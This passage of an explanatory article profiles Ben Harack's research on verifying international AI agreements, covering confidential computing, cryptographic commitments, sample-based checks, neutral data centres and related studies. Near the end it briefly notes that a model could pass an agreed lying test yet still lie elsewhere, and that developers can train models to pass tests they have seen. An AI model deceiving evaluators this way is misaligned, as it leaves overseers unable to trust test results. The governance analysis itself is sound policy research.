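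Harack himself hopes for more than access to good models. He told the department that mid-sized economies could be a "strong third voice" in a world that the United States and China would otherwise dominate, and that a neutral, collaborative option would make war less likely. This part of the argument is the closest to his doctoral research and the least certain. A third group might help the other two find common ground, and it would have more influence over any future agreement, including one like the IAIO. But it would also be another competitor in the race, and stronger militaries are one of its stated benefits. In the bargaining model of war, a new frontier developer is itself a shift in power. Much would depend on whether Beijing believed that a group of mostly American allies was neutral.

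### The people he writes with

Harack's most frequent collaborator is Trager, AIGI's co-director, who is also at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Much of Trager's work is about how states compete over dangerous technology and how they might regulate it together. In an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast from shortly before the certification paper came out, he discussed the record of past international regulation and the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe.

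Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations lists six publications by Harack: the five above and the 2025 report on verification. Trager co-wrote all of them except the multinational blueprint. Ranjit Lall, an Oxford scholar who has written a book on what makes international institutions work, co-wrote four. Anka Reuel of Stanford, Julia Morse of the University of California, Santa Barbara, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute and Martinet each co-wrote three. Bengio also co-wrote three, although one Oxford listing of the paper on rivals omits him.

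Two of the certification paper's authors worked at Microsoft, which had called for AI regulation. Their knowledge of the industry was presumably useful, but the paper acknowledges that large companies also have a commercial interest in uniform rules. It states that it does not necessarily represent the views of its authors' employers.

Long author lists make it hard to tell who contributed what. The certification paper has the shortest list, with twelve names, and the summit paper has thirty. The blueprint lists its authors alphabetically, so Harack's eighth place doesn't show how much he contributed. Only the interview makes it public that he did much of the supporting work. His role is clearest in the certification paper, where he is second author and a corresponding author, and in the verification report, which one co-author's personal research publications page says he and Trager led.

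## How does he think states could check each other's compliance?

States will rarely limit their own AI unless they can find out whether their rivals are doing the same. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which AI agreements states could check and what equipment they would need. Harack is the corresponding author and the first of 27 authors, who are listed roughly in order of contribution. On 15 October 2025 he spoke to Oxford's International Relations Society about what AI verification could mean for war, peace and prosperity, according to OxTalks, the university's events listing. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published his essay for general readers, *AI Verification*, on 15 April 2026.

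The essay begins by noting that a parent can usually see whether a child has brushed its teeth, while information about a nuclear-armed rival may be incomplete, secret or deliberately misleading. Harack thinks AI is closer to arms control, and he concludes that verifying it is possible but not trivial.

He expects verification to help with prosperity, peace and safety. Customers and importing countries are more likely to buy an AI service if its maker can prove, for example, that it deletes their data. Peace may depend on evidence that a rival's civilian computers are not doing military work, or that nobody is building superintelligence. Safety rules also need proof of compliance, since a careful company loses out if its competitors can secretly skip the precautions. The commercial argument may matter most at first, because it gives companies a reason to pay for verification technology before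 any treaty exists.

### Which agreements could states verify?

Harack and colleagues cover civilian and military AI, both in data centres and in mobile devices. They pessimistically assume that developers will be able to split the training of a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly make the same amount of computing far more powerful. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

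A plan that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. If the authors had assumed that every powerful model needs one giant site, their plan would fail as soon as somebody trained one across twenty small sites. They rated several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
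| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect dangerous computations and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling is the easiest to verify because members of a joint institution can normally see what it does with their money and chips. Sharing has "political limits" because the recipient can rarely prove that it will not copy, sell or divert what it receives, so the sender has to tolerate some risk of misuse.

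The most important change is that rules for data centres become verifiable. Satellites can reveal a large building and its power supply, and spies may learn more, but no state can reliably follow all the computations inside a rival's data centres without the rival's cooperation. The authors use "Prover" for the state that shows it has followed the rules and "Verifier" for the state or institution that checks. They focus on chips because chips are physical objects that people can count, inspect and guard, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

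### Starting with existing chips

Both sides have secrets to protect. The Prover does not want to reveal a model or training method that gives it a commercial or military lead. The Verifier has to hide its tests, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) also argued in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI*. A test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass it without making the model safer.

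Harack would start with confidential computing rather than human inspectors, who are a poor solution because their memories can't be erased. Confidential computing is a feature of recent AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that hides data from outsiders while the chip works on it. Both sides first read and approve the code for a test. The chip then produces a signed record of the software it is running, so each side can confirm it is the approved code. Each side sends in encrypted data, and only the agreed result comes out.

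His main example is a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, with the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how it worked. A researcher wrote the test using made-up copies of the files, and staff at both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The actual model and questions then went to an H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, which ran the test and returned the answer to the researcher. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and computing took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

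This test used public data, although the essay describes it as a test on private data. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The demonstration showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it together, but no real secret was at risk.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial in which two outside bodies, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. OpenMined's acknowledgements include a "Ben Harrack", who is probably Harack. NIST, the American standards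 agency, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations.

This is good evidence for Harack's claim that the method is ready for commercial models. However, everyone in these trials wanted them to succeed, while some rival states would want to cheat or steal.

### A stronger scheme for rivals

He proposes "verifiable confidential computing" for them. This would keep a state's computations secret but let the state prove later exactly what it did. It relies on cryptographic commitments, each a short string calculated from a piece of data. Nobody can work out the data from the string, but anyone who later receives the data can repeat the calculation and see whether the strings match. They will not match if someone has changed even one character of the data.

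Suppose a Prover wants to train a model. Inspectors from both sides first examine the hardware in its data centre and install sensors to detect tampering. During training, the hardware produces commitments to the data, the code and the successive versions of the model. The Verifier receives these commitments but none of the underlying material.

Later the Prover encrypts the material and sends it to a neutral data centre, possibly in a third country, that both sides monitor. Computers there recalculate the commitments, which exposes any attempt to replace the real records with cleaner ones. They then run the Verifier's secret tests. Both sides learn whether the Prover passed, and the facility deletes everything else.

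Harack and colleagues suggest producing the commitments with either the confidential computing already available on some chips or a new device on the network connections between machines. An outsider cannot check the whole structure of a cutting-edge chip without destroying it, but a network device could use older, simpler parts that both sides inspect or even manufacture together. States could also use both methods at once, so that a cheating state would have to defeat two systems.

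Under the 2023 certification plan, a lenient national regulator could have protected its own country's companies. In this plan, the Verifier's tests run on the actual records, so leniency would be much harder to hide.

The scheme does not by itself solve the commitment problem, since a state can obey every rule until it is strong enough to leave. As a partial solution, Harack and his co-authors propose that states move some of their AI computing power into neutral data centres, so that a state leaving the agreement would lose that computing power. This would make states' promises more believable, but governments would have to put valuable computers where they cannot fully control them.

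### How many records must the Verifier check?

Testing everything may cost too much, so Harack and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of inference, the everyday use of a finished model. The same arithmetic would apply to training, as in this illustration with invented numbers.

If a Prover commits to 1,000 segments of a training run and 20 of them break the rules, a Verifier that checks 50 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation. The chance that the first segment is clean is 980/1,000, the chance that the next is also clean is 979/999, and so on. Multiplying all 50 fractions gives about a 0.35 chance that the Verifier finds no violations. If it checks 200 segments, its chance of finding at least one rises to about 99%.

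The Verifier must choose the segments after the Prover has committed to all of them. Otherwise the Prover could make sure the chosen ones showed no violations.

Even the smaller sample could deter a state that plans to cheat repeatedly. If it broke the rules in the same way in three training runs, its chance of escaping all three checks would be less than 5%. But sampling is unlikely to catch a rare violation. If only one segment in 1,000 breaks the rules, checking 50 finds it 5% of the time and checking 200 finds it 20%. This is a serious problem for inference, because a small amount of use might be enough to help somebody create a biological or cyber weapon, as the authors warn.

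### What could go wrong?

The limit Harack stresses most is that companies developed confidential computing for commercial purposes, not to withstand great powers. He thinks it is probably good enough for work of low or medium sensitivity, but would not bet on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Harack and colleagues say that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state, and they expect reaching that level to take years. The neutral data centre would need even better protection because it would hold secrets from both sides, and they say it is not yet clear that anyone can build one.

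The scheme also cannot fully check AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, which is a large gap because many now do. It covers only computers that the Verifier knows about, so states would still need satellites and intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres.

Another problem is that a model could pass an agreed test for lying and still lie in a situation the test did not include. Confidential computing can prove that the model passed the test. Harack makes a much stronger claim in his essay, that developers could show that their models will not lie to customers and regulators.

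States do not need perfect verification, though. In 1988 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union while telling senators that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He argued that the treaty's layers of checks were good enough. A government considering an AI agreement would likewise have to weigh the risk of undetected cheating against the risk of having no agreement.

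### Why weapons are harder

Harack and his co-authors are much less hopeful about verifying compliance for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. To confirm that software cannot fire a weapon by itself, an inspector may have to study how the weapon works. Almost any detail of the design could help an enemy defeat it, so states have a strong reason to refuse inspection. The owner could also install different software afterward.

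Each weapon could record what it does. Its owner would commit to the records, then let a neutral body examine them after the fighting, perhaps years later, to avoid revealing plans during the war. But the laws of war are hard to turn into a computer test, so people would probably have to read some of the records and would learn military secrets from them. Automatic enforcement would be no easier, because an army is unlikely to accept a weapon that shuts down when a chip detects a violation.

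Military computing away from the battlefield may be easier to check. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing AI chips in shipping containers after a joint inspection. The owner could then move a container to a secret location, and it would keep sending evidence that nobody had tampered with it. They call this idea highly speculative.

These difficulties weaken the case that verification can keep the peace, because the AI that would matter most in a battle is the hardest to check. But developers usually train powerful models in data centres, so two states might still be able to limit the models they build even if they could not agree on how their weapons use them.

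### What should governments do first?

Harack and his colleagues recommend several steps a government can take alone. It can track AI chips, write its own tests and keep parts of them secret. It can also keep AI data centres away from advanced weapons and other sensitive equipment, so that foreign inspectors could one day visit without seeing anything else. They also say governments should let researchers from rival countries discuss the technical problems together. Those researchers would need to test confidential computing against very skilled attackers, develop the network devices and plan a neutral data centre. Harack and his colleagues also recommend large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

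They estimate that specialists could design, build and deploy the new devices in as little as several months. A crash programme for a few key data centres might take about a year, and a more robust system with wider coverage might take one to three years of intense effort. They say the cost of using the network devices on a large scale is still an open question. Counting chips and choosing sensible sites should be fairly cheap, but guarding a neutral data centre against the world's best spies would be expensive.

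The timetable looks optimistic, because the authors also expect that securing data centres against capable states will take years. A system built in one year would probably have to leave out the most secret work. It would also need political will. Without that, they expect most AI computing to remain unverifiable. Laboratories that agreed limits on frontier AI among themselves would face the same problem of proving compliance.

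### Do other researchers agree?

In the same month, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features on the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think states will probably be able to get around the hardware methods until research makes substantial progress.

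The two studies differ on what to rely on in the meantime. Baker and colleagues think the methods that depend on people could be ready soonest, because a whistleblower needs no new technology. Harack and his co-authors agree that these methods are quick to set up, but would use them alongside the hardware. They trust them less for secret military work, where a government can choose loyal staff or threaten potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues also set themselves an easier task by considering only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, while Harack's group wanted methods that could extend to smaller models and data centres.

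Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart had addressed many of the same questions in November 2024, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building very powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their paper, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Data centres could also log their work, and inspectors could rerun part of it on trusted machines. But like Harack, they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

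The timing differs partly because the groups want to check different rules. A ban on very large training runs is a blunt rule, and an inspector may be able to enforce much of it by checking how many chips a site has and how they are connected. Checking a rule about what a model has learned or how it behaves requires access to far more sensitive information. Harack and colleagues note that blunt rules are easier to accept on security grounds but also hinder harmless work. States that wanted an agreement quickly might therefore have to start with a blunter one than they would like.

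The three studies agree, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. Scher is one of Harack's co-authors, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, worked on both 2025 studies.

The United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board has considered similar tools in a brief on frontier AI. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the brief covers confidential computing and jointly operated data centres, and suggests starting by tracking computing power. The brief is an independent assessment, not the UN's official position.

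*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) cites the Oxford study without discussing it, and examines which of 24 tools used by nuclear inspectors would suit AI. A public database of news, research papers and company announcements seemed the most feasible, since researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre scored low because no international body has the power to demand them. Harack's group avoids this obstacle at first by asking each government to count its own chips, though a rival would still have to decide whether to believe the count.
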